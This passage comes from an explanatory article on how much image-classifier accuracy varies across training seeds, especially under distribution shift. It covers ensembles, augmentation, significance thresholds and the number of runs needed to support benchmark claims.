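Here *W* is a table of random weights (not the space in the previous theorem), and *σ* is a simple nonlinear function. Training changes only the output weights *θ*, so the randomness in a run comes from *W*. If the network has more hidden units than training examples, many choices of *θ* fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest one.

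For very large networks and datasets, two random choices of *W* lead to the same error on familiar data, but the two networks' predictions differ nearly as much as that error allows. D'Amour and colleagues also added the same small displacement, chosen to harm one network, to every test input. That network's error roughly tripled, while the error of another network with equal held-out performance hardly rose.

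Runs of this model differ even though the training inputs vary in every direction, whereas the two-weight example relied on a feature that stays constant in training. Having more weights than the data can determine is enough to give each run its own weak points.

However, the displacement has to be tailored to one run, and the analysis implies that it barely affects other networks. Fog and pixelation were not designed against any particular seed. The analysis therefore explains how runs with equal held-out scores can have different weaknesses, but not why accuracy on the same pixelated photographs differs by several points across 50 ordinary runs.

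### What the simple models leave unexplained

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, is a problem for the linear explanation. Jordan used it in his ImageNet training. In a linear model with his settings, a weight that the data never affected would shrink to less than a millionth of its initial value, so the initial weights would have no visible effect on results on sketches. His networks still had a true spread of 0.257 points on sketches, so something other than untouched initial weights must cause them to differ.

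Linear models also lack the instability of deep networks. When Summers and Dinneen changed one weight of a linear classifier by the smallest possible amount, no test predictions changed. In networks with one hidden layer, the same change produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.28 points if the layer was fully connected and 0.14 points if it was convolutional.

A plausible account of deep networks combines the two ideas. Small differences between runs grow during training and lead to different weights. The runs still learn to give the same answers wherever the training images determine them, which is enough to equalise accuracy on new images of the same kind. Nothing in training constrains how they classify pixelated images or line drawings, so their accuracy on those images can differ. This account has not been tested as a whole, and it can't predict how much runs will vary on a given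 kind of image. For example, it doesn't explain why ResNet-50 runs vary three times as much under pixelation as under contrast changes.

### Whether pretraining makes runs more alike

If all runs start from the same pretrained weights, the leftover part of those weights is the same in each, so the two-weight classifier would have no seed spread. It could still be inaccurate, since every run would fail on blocky pictures if the pretrained *w*₂ were −1.5.

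The 2020 measurements by D'Amour and colleagues give mixed support to the idea that pretraining narrows the spread between seeds. The spread was smaller for the pretrained BiT than for ResNet-50, trained from scratch, on pixelated photographs, but larger under contrast changes. This is partly because ResNet-50 classified only 9.1% of the low-contrast images correctly, compared with 46.2% for BiT, and accuracies close to zero have little room to vary. One way to adjust for this is to convert accuracies to the probit scale, which Miller and colleagues used for their linear trend.

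| Corruption, highest severity | ResNet-50 spread (points) | BiT spread (points) | ResNet-50 spread (probit) | BiT spread (probit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Contrast | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

On this scale, BiT's runs varied about a quarter as much as ResNet-50's under pixelation, half as much under motion blur, and just as much under contrast changes. Pretraining may well have reduced the effect of the seed for some corruptions, but BiT is also a much larger network, and its size may explain the reduction instead.

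The spread that remained doesn't refute the theory, because most of the BiT runs began with random weights in their new final layer. The spread among the ten runs whose new weights began at zero would show how much runs differ when they start from exactly the same weights.

### Good and bad runs from the same starting point

A study of a more abstract task suggests that such runs can differ a great deal. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to decide whether the two objects in a picture are the same. The objects were random squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographs of real things. The team fine-tuned each network on one of these four kinds and tested it on all four, with five seeds for each combination.

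A CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles did best, with a median accuracy of 99.6% on new squiggles and between 96.7% and 99.1% on the three unfamiliar kinds of object. Four of its five runs were nearly perfect on the unfamiliar objects, but one was much worse on all three kinds, which the medians don't show. A CLIP ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters showed the same split, with three good runs and two bad ones.

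According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the runs differed only in how the program grouped the training images into batches, because all began with the same pretrained weights. This assumes that the added final layer also started identically. In the linear theory, data order can't make runs differ, since every order leads to the same final weights. Here, the order must have led some runs to learn a rule that works for any two objects and others to learn one that works mainly for squiggles or characters.

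Five seeds are too few to estimate how common bad runs are, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. The split across all three unfamiliar sets appeared in only two of the eight combinations of CLIP network and training set, although those were the two that generalised best. The task is artificial, and nothing so extreme has appeared among ImageNet runs, whose accuracies on sketches differ by tenths of a point.

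In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with many more runs, though they used sequences of brackets instead of images. They trained 270 small transformers to judge the sequences. In the training data, a network could succeed either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out sequences.

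Li and colleagues then tested them on sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, where the two rules give opposite answers. Most networks consistently followed one rule or the other. Which rule a network learned depended mainly on its depth and on weight decay, but also on the seed. As with the bird and its background, the training data fit two rules equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

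Weight decay made the networks behave more uniformly on these sequences. When judging unfamiliar sequences, all the one-layer networks trained with it counted, whereas some trained without it used only the first symbol. But weight decay favoured checking the nesting in two-layer networks and counting in networks with one or three layers, so greater agreement between runs did not always mean agreement on the intended rule.

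### Combining several runs

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks into one prediction. Summers and Dinneen measured how much ensembles of their CIFAR-10 networks varied, and tested a less compute-intensive version that combines five snapshots from a single training run. The last column of the table gives the limit on test-set noise, calculated from the disagreement rate as before.

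| Classifier | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two such classifiers (%) | Largest possible noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.26 | 10.7 | 0.23 |
| Ensemble of 2 | 0.19 | 6.9 | 0.19 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.12 | 4.1 | 0.14 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.11 | 2.9 | 0.12 |
| Five snapshots of one run | 0.19 | 6.1 | 0.17 |

Ensembles clearly give more repeatable predictions for individual images, which may be valuable in itself. For example, a patient's scan is less likely to get a different answer after the system is retrained. The standard deviation of accuracy also falls, but by about as much as lower noise alone would produce, so the fall is not evidence that ensembles differ less in quality than single runs do.

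On ImageNet, snapshots reduced disagreement between classifiers from 20.7% to 14.4% of images, but the standard deviation of accuracy stayed at about 0.1 points. With 20 runs, a modest change in that standard deviation would have been hard to detect.

Summers and Dinneen did not test ensembles under shift. The two-weight example suggests ensembles should help when the runs' leftover weights scatter around a harmless value. An ensemble that averages the scores of ten runs behaves like a single classifier with the average of their *w*₂ values. That average has a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 1, so the share of classifiers that fail on blocky pictures would drop from 32% to about 0.2%.

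Ensembling helps less when some runs learn the right rule and others learn the wrong one. If one run in five learned the wrong rule, those runs would be the majority in about 6% of ensembles of five randomly chosen runs. If two in five did, they would be the majority in about 32%. If most runs rely on the background, adding more of them makes the ensemble more consistently wrong.

Snapshots might help less under shift than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. In the linear example, *w*₂ stays the same throughout a run, so combining snapshots changes nothing. Only combining separate runs with different initial weights would help. Deep networks may behave differently, since all their weights can change during training.

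The same reasoning applies to weight averaging, which combines several networks into one by averaging their weights. For a linear classifier, averaging the weights of separate runs is identical to averaging their scores, while averaging weights from different points in one run leaves *w*₂ unchanged. For deep networks, averaging runs trained from scratch usually gives a poor model because their weights don't correspond, so engineers normally average runs fine-tuned from a shared start, which are also the runs most likely to share a weakness. The large seed experiments on corrupted photographs and sketches did not include weight averaging, so they don't show how much it would narrow the spread.

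Test-time augmentation, which averages one network's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of an image, also reduces disagreement between runs and needs no extra training. With flips and 81 crops, it reduced disagreement between CIFAR-10 runs from 10.7% to 6.9%, the same level as an ensemble of two. However, the network must process every copy each time it classifies an image.

### Changing what the network sees in training

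In the two-weight example, the most direct remedy is to include some blocky pictures in the training data. Every run would then move *w*₂ to zero, because blockiness is unrelated to whether a picture shows a bird or a car. Randomly altering the training images could have this effect in a real network. It should make runs more alike for the kinds of change included, but perhaps not for others. For example, runs trained on blurred photographs could still differ on pixelated ones.

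The evidence is indirect. Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs without random alterations varied more than equally accurate runs trained on fewer images, but he measured this on held-out images, and part of the difference was probably noise. When he combined many networks of each kind, accuracy rose to 91.2% for those trained without alterations and 89.8% for those trained on fewer images. The larger gain suggests that the networks trained without alterations made more varied mistakes, which would make their test accuracy vary more even if the networks were equally good. Jordan leaves the mechanism open. No experiment of comparable size appears to show how alterations affect the spread between seeds on corrupted photographs or sketches.

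A few well-chosen images may be enough when the problem is a misleading correlation between features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network to recognise hair colour from only 64 portraits, chosen to break such a correlation. It was more robust than a network fine-tuned on all of CelebA's more than 160,000 training portraits. They did not measure variation between seeds, but in principle, images that show which cue matters should reduce that variation as well as improve robustness.

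Higher average robustness doesn't guarantee that runs become more alike. The training method in *Suppress and Diversify* raised accuracy on corrupted photographs with all eight seeds, but the seed spread was still 1 point.

Larger networks and longer training may not help much either, judging by the image generators. Dufour and colleagues trained networks of four sizes for up to two million updates, and at every size the standard deviation between seeds stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the average FID. Adjusting one setting separately for each trained network and each set of generated pictures roughly halved the relative spread, from 1.26% to 0.67%. But the adjustment also moved eight of the 25 networks by at least five places in the ranking, and seeds that ranked among the best before it often did not afterwards.

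## What a single training run can support as a benchmark claim

No common technique reliably removes the seed spread under shift, so readers of a robustness table have to judge how much a score from one run can show. The answer depends on which of these claims the score has to support:

- this trained model classifies 25% of sketches correctly;
- this training method beats that one on sketches;
- this architecture is more robust than that one.

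A single run is enough to support a claim about the model it produced. Other seeds are irrelevant to that claim, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of test images. With 50,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most 0.44 percentage points. For this reason, the analysis of repeated training in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) excludes cases where someone buys access to a finished model or judges one in a competition.

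Two finished models can be compared in the same way. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) compared versions of a vision transformer on the ImageNet validation images. One version scored 0.21 points below another (95% interval 0.02 to 0.40), though the difference was no longer significant after correction for two comparisons. The interval describes how these two models would compare on other photographs. As Li and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover how the difference might change if both versions were trained again.

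A claim about a training method covers every model the method might produce, and a single run provides only one of them. A claim about an architecture is even broader, because the result may also depend on the training recipe and the kind of shift.

### How large a gap has to be

Bouthillier and colleagues describe a standard test for comparing two methods. In its two-sided form, with *k* runs of each method and seed spreads *s*₁ and *s*₂, the difference in average accuracy has to exceed

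1.96 × √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/*k*)

If two equally good methods have the same seed spread *s* and each is trained once, their scores will differ by at least 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or about 2.77 times the spread, only 5% of the time. This threshold is 0.71 points on ImageNet-Sketch, where the spread is 0.257 points, and 6.7 points on photographs with the most severe pixelation, where the spread is 2.4 points.

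A smaller lead may be real, but a single pair of runs can easily put the methods in the wrong order. Suppose one method is on average 0.3 points better on sketches. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.257 = 0.36 points. The true lead is therefore 0.83 standard deviations, and the worse method will score higher about 20% of the time.

Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, gives a formula for the smallest lead that an experiment can reliably detect. For a true lead *d*, equal spreads and an 80% chance of detection, it can be rearranged to give the number of runs per method:

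*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)²

Detecting a 0.5-point lead on sketches takes 15.7 × (0.257/0.5)² = 4.1 runs, or five in practice. Detecting a 1-point lead under heavy pixelation takes about 90 runs. The table ignores test-set noise and rounds the number of runs up. The first five rows use the spreads of Jordan's ResNet-18, and the other rows use those of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 at the highest severity.

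| Test images | Seed spread (points) | Gap needed with one run each (points) | Chance that a true 0.3-point lead reverses | Runs per method to detect 0.5 points | Runs per method to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.034 | 0.09 | Under 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 | 0.20 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 | 0.50 | 12% | 3 | 1 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 | 0.50 | 12% | 3 | 1 |
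| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | 0.71 | 20% | 5 | 2 |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 1.9 | 38% | 31 | 8 |
| Contrast | 0.8 | 2.2 | 40% | 41 | 11 |
| Pixelation | 2.4 | 6.7 | 46% | 362 | 91 |

Ignoring noise makes almost no difference under pixelation, but on the familiar photographs in the validation set, where the observed spread was 0.118 points, it raises the threshold from 0.09 to 0.33. The calculations also assume that researchers already know the spread. If they have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need slightly more runs, such as six instead of five for the half-point lead on sketches.

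Jordan suggests that if all runs have the same underlying accuracy, practitioners can confidently train once per configuration. The table supports this for familiar photographs, as long as the accuracy gap between configurations is larger than the noise between runs. Under heavy pixelation, a single pair of runs identifies the better configuration only slightly more often than chance when its lead is 0.3 points.

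Even with the threshold, published results can mislead if researchers report only those that pass it. If one method's true lead on sketches were 0.3 points, its measured lead would exceed the 0.71-point threshold in about 13% of single-run comparisons, and each of those would overstate the lead by more than a factor of two. Under pixelation, a true 1-point lead would produce a significant result about 6% of the time, and in a fifth of those cases the worse method would appear to win.

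### Why an average over corruptions is steadier

Most papers that use ImageNet-C report an average over its 15 corruptions, which can vary much less than the score on one of them. If each corruption has a seed spread of *s*, and the correlation between any two across runs is *r*, the spread of the average is

*s* × √((1 + 14*r*)/15)

If scores on the 15 corruptions are uncorrelated, averaging them shrinks the spread by a factor of √15, to about a quarter of *s*, because a run that scores low on pixelation is no more likely than any other to score low on fog. With a correlation of 0.2, the spread shrinks only to half of *s*, and with a perfect correlation it doesn't shrink. The five severities of one corruption presumably produce similar rankings of the runs, so averaging over all 75 versions should reduce the spread by much less than a factor of √75.

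D'Amour and colleagues measured only four of the 15 corruptions. Suppose, as a guess, that the other 11 each had a spread of 0.8 points. The average over all 15 at the highest severity would then have a spread of 0.25 points if the scores were uncorrelated across corruptions, and 0.87 points if they were perfectly correlated. The corresponding thresholds for one run of each method are 0.7 and 2.4 points.

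For the full ImageNet-C average, the spread measured in *Suppress and Diversify* (1.00 points, or 0.50 without the best run) gives a threshold of 2.8 or 1.4 points. Both spreads are well above 0.25, which suggests that runs that do well on one corruption tend to do well on others, but the unusual training method may have caused this. Scoring a few dozen ordinary runs on all 75 versions would give a much better threshold.

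### How published gains compare

Some published gains are far too large to be due to the seed. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and its average score on corrupted photographs was more than 16 points above those of copies trained the ordinary way. That is nearly six times the threshold based on a 1-point spread, so one run is enough to show that this recipe beats ordinary training on that average.

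The gain in *Suppress and Diversify* is less clear-cut. The method's eight runs average 2.5 points above the ordinary network on ImageNet-C. If both methods had a spread of 1 point, a single pair of runs with that gap would fall just short of the 2.8-point threshold. With a true lead of 2.5 points, the order would reverse in about 4% of pairs, but one pair could easily show a lead of 1 point or 4. Repeating the method with eight seeds therefore made the claim much stronger than the usual single run would have.

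Small differences between architectures are harder to defend. DenseNet-169 and DPN-68 have similar held-out accuracy, but DenseNet-169 leads by 1.2 points on Taori and colleagues' corruption tests. With one run each, that gap is convincing only if the spread across seeds is below about 0.43 points, and nobody has measured the spread for either network.

### A ranking that changed on repetition

Li and colleagues used ImageNet-R to compare two variants of a classifier that looks at the whole picture at low resolution and then zooms in on up to four regions. The variants differ only in whether they blur the edges of wide crops. In the original single runs, the variant without blurring scored 85.90% and the one with blurring 85.13%, a gap of 0.77 points. They then trained both with three seeds, and the variant with blurring scored 0.10 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82.

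The interval is compatible with no difference, or with a gain or loss large enough to matter. It is wide mainly because there were only three pairs of runs. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.29 points. Estimating that figure from three values raises the multiplier in the interval formula from 1.96 to 4.30. If the standard deviation were known exactly, the interval would extend only from about −0.23 to 0.43. Detecting a true 0.10-point gain with 80% power would take about 66 pairs of runs.

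The change in ranking can't be attributed to the seed alone, because the original runs used three GPUs and the repeats used one. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on most of ImageNet-R and tested them on the remaining 3,000 images, so the models had already trained on renditions. On a test set this small, the 0.10-point gain amounts to three images and the original 0.77-point gap to 23.

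They reported each run's accuracy at its best epoch, which they picked using the test images. The original run without blurring scored 85.90% at its best epoch and 84.87% at its last, so the choice of epoch changed the score by more than the variants differed from each other.

Three seeds can be enough to detect a large gain. On Stanford Cars, a dataset for recognising car models, the full version of the new classifier beat the original by an average of 2.44 points across three seeds. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.60, which gives an interval from about 1.0 to 3.9 points. But the full version had trained for longer. When Li and colleagues gave both versions the same additional training, the gap in single runs was 0.76 points. More seeds would have made the 2.44-point estimate more precise, but would not have corrected for the unequal training.

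### What else should vary

Bouthillier and colleagues argue that researchers who change only the initial weights measure a minor part of the uncertainty. They studied five tasks, including image classification on CIFAR-10, and varied one source of randomness at a time over 200 runs. Drawing new training and test examples from the data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as repeating the search for good training settings such as the learning rate.

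Most of the variance from redrawing the data was close to what a finite test set would produce by chance, which agrees with Jordan's results. The resulting advice is to use several random splits of the data instead of one fixed test set. This is harder under distribution shift because ImageNet-Sketch is a single collection that no model should train on. Researchers can still resample its images to estimate test-set noise without extra training, and they can redraw the ordinary training photographs for each run.

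Shared settings limit how much repeated runs can show. The formula for averaging corruptions also applies to runs, with *k* runs in place of 15 corruptions and the correlation due to shared settings. If that correlation were 0.3, ten runs would be equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number to 3.3. A training recipe that happens to suit one architecture will favour it in every run, so more seeds alone can't establish that the architecture itself is more robust.

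A fully independent repetition includes a new search for the training settings. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours of computing for 100 such repetitions, compared with 21 hours for 100 runs that shared one set of settings. When the runs with shared settings varied only the initial weights, all 100 together were at best as informative as two full repetitions. When they also varied the data, its order and every other random choice, the 100 runs were as informative as two to 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. Varying all of these took no more computing than varying the initial weights alone.

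### Asking how often one method wins

Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging methods by how often a run of one beats a run of the other, rather than by a minimum gap in average accuracy. They suggest calling a method meaningfully better if it wins at least 75% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a true lead of 0.95 standard deviations across seeds, which is about 0.25 points on sketches and 2.3 under heavy pixelation. The 0.3-point lead on sketches would just qualify, although it reverses in one out of five comparisons between single runs.

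They calculate that 29 pairs of runs are enough to keep both kinds of error at 5%. Their rule accepts a method if the confidence interval for its winning rate lies entirely above 50% and extends beyond 75%. A method with 20 wins in 29 pairs would pass, because its interval would run from about 52% to 86%. The rule therefore rejects methods that are clearly below the 75% standard, but an accepted method may still fall short of that standard.

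They used simulations based on their five tasks to compare this rule with the common practice of requiring a fixed gap. They set the gap at 2.0 times the total spread to match the average improvement in published results.

| Decision rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap, one run each | About 10% | About 75% |
| Fixed gap, average of 50 runs each | Under 5% | About 90% |
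| Winning rate, 50 pairs of runs | About 5% | About 30% |

The 50-run averages do poorly because the fixed gap is about twice the lead that the 75% standard requires. Even with perfect measurements, many worthwhile improvements would fall short of it. The averages would do much better with a threshold based on the spread and the number of runs.

With one run of each method, a lead must exceed 2.77 standard deviations to be significant, so the average published improvement in these records would not qualify. That standard deviation includes variation from data and settings as well as the seed, and every task used test data similar to the training data. The comparison still suggests that single-run claims were often weaker than they looked, even without distribution shift.

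Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend pairing, in which both methods use the same data, data order and other random choices in each pair of runs. This helps if the random choices that raise one method's score also raise the other's. The benefit may be small for the seed, since Summers and Dinneen found that the slightest change to one weight was enough to make two runs diverge. Pairing is more likely to help when the training data or test images vary too.

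### The cost of more runs

One objection to requiring dozens of runs is that most researchers lack the computing power. Picard accepts that reporting one run made sense when computing power was scarce, because a single result was better than none. He compares this with physics, where researchers announce early results quickly and others later confirm or refute them. He argues that deep learning results usually don't get this later check.

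His own study was limited by computing time. He had 1,000 hours on one graphics processor, so on ImageNet he could only fine-tune pretrained networks. He estimated that training from scratch would have taken 50 to 100 times the ImageNet budget. Li and colleagues report about 210 processor-hours for one 50-epoch run on ImageNet. At that rate, five runs of each of two methods would take 2,100 hours. Detecting a 1-point lead under heavy pixelation would require about 90 runs of each, which would take about 38,000 hours, or more than four years on a single processor.

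The objection is therefore strong for small gains on the least stable tests and weak for a half-point gain on sketches. Researchers can also share baseline runs. If a benchmark's maintainers measured the baseline's average and standard deviation over many runs, a single run of a new method with the same standard deviation would need to beat that average by 1.96 standard deviations instead of 2.77. That would lower the threshold from 0.71 to 0.50 points on sketches and from 6.7 to 4.7 under pixelation. Researchers can also test each trained model on every shift, so they don't need separate runs for each one.

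Huang investigated whether records from training could make a given number of runs more informative. Suppose that runs with an unusually low error on validation images a third of the way through training tend to finish with unusually high accuracy. Some of the variation in final accuracy is then predictable, and subtracting it leaves less uncertainty about the average:

adjusted accuracy = final accuracy − *b* × (early error − average early error)

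Here *b* describes how final accuracy changes with early error, and each method has its own *b*. Using one value for both methods could remove part of the real difference between them, since a better method may also have a lower early error. Huang uses the adjusted scores only to calculate the uncertainty and leaves the measured difference between methods unchanged.

He trained three architectures 50 times on each of three small image datasets, 450 runs in total. With 50 runs per architecture, the adjustment narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. About ten extra runs would have produced the same narrowing as the largest of these reductions. With only ten runs, the adjustment widened the interval in all nine comparisons, because *b* was too uncertain.

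The records contained between 672 and 1,719 candidate predictors for each architecture and dataset, and choosing the one most correlated with final accuracy increased the variance in six of nine cases. Huang therefore recommends choosing the predictor in advance and reporting the unadjusted interval alongside the adjusted one.

The adjustment didn't change any conclusion in his study. The gaps between architectures ranged from 1.0 to 12.3 points, and each would have been significant with one run per architecture.

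He didn't test the method on shifted images, where it would be most useful but may also be hardest to apply. As a rule of thumb, a predictor must explain more than 1/*n* of the variance to be worth using with *n* runs. Among Jordan's networks, even final validation accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance on sketches, so a similar predictor would be worth using only with more than 100 runs. Accuracy on a few shifted images during training might explain more of the variance, provided those images were not part of the final test.

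### Reporting the best seed

Researchers can raise a method's reported score by training it several times and publishing the best run. The best of ten runs averages 1.54 standard deviations above the method's true average, or 0.4 points on sketches and 3.7 under heavy pixelation. Researchers who do this for their own method but train the baseline once can expect a gap of that size even when the two methods are equally good.

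Picard recommends reporting the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds, along with the number of runs. He also describes a stricter rule in DAWNBench's CIFAR-10 contest, which required 50 runs with at least half above 94% accuracy, so a single lucky run could not qualify. In one good entry, 41 of the 50 runs exceeded 94%, and accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 94.5%.

The best run may still be the right one to use, because a run's lead under shift can be real. If an engineer picks the best of ten runs on one set of labelled sketches and measures it again on another, the second measurement is a sound result about that model, but it isn't evidence that the training method is better.

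*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* rejects this defence for certified robustness. It argues that choosing a seed by its test result amounts to tuning on the test set, and that a large gain from the seed alone gives little confidence that the model has learned anything general. Measuring the chosen model on new images answers the first objection, but the second is harder to dismiss if the model will later encounter conditions that neither the test set nor the new images cover.

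That study reports an extreme case of the problem with single runs. Ten networks trained on handwritten digits had a standard deviation of 0.057 points in accuracy but 28.9 points in certified robustness. With that much spread, comparing one run of each of two methods could establish that one is better only if it led by more than 80 points. The paper lists 11 earlier studies that claimed improvements of 2.0 to 9.9 points without confidence intervals, and concludes that seed variation makes such results unconvincing.

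The variation among the digit networks is real. Each network was tested on only 100 images, but noise could account for at most 5 of the 28.9 points. Test accuracy varied less, partly because training stopped as soon as it reached 99.4%.

The evidence against the 11 earlier studies is also indirect. The ten networks had only four layers and ordinary training, whereas methods for certified robustness train networks to resist small alterations, which may make results vary less between runs. In a second experiment, on photographs of frost on Mars, the spread was only 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of the six sizes of alteration tested, and noise could explain most of that. Retraining a few of the published methods with several seeds would test their gains directly.
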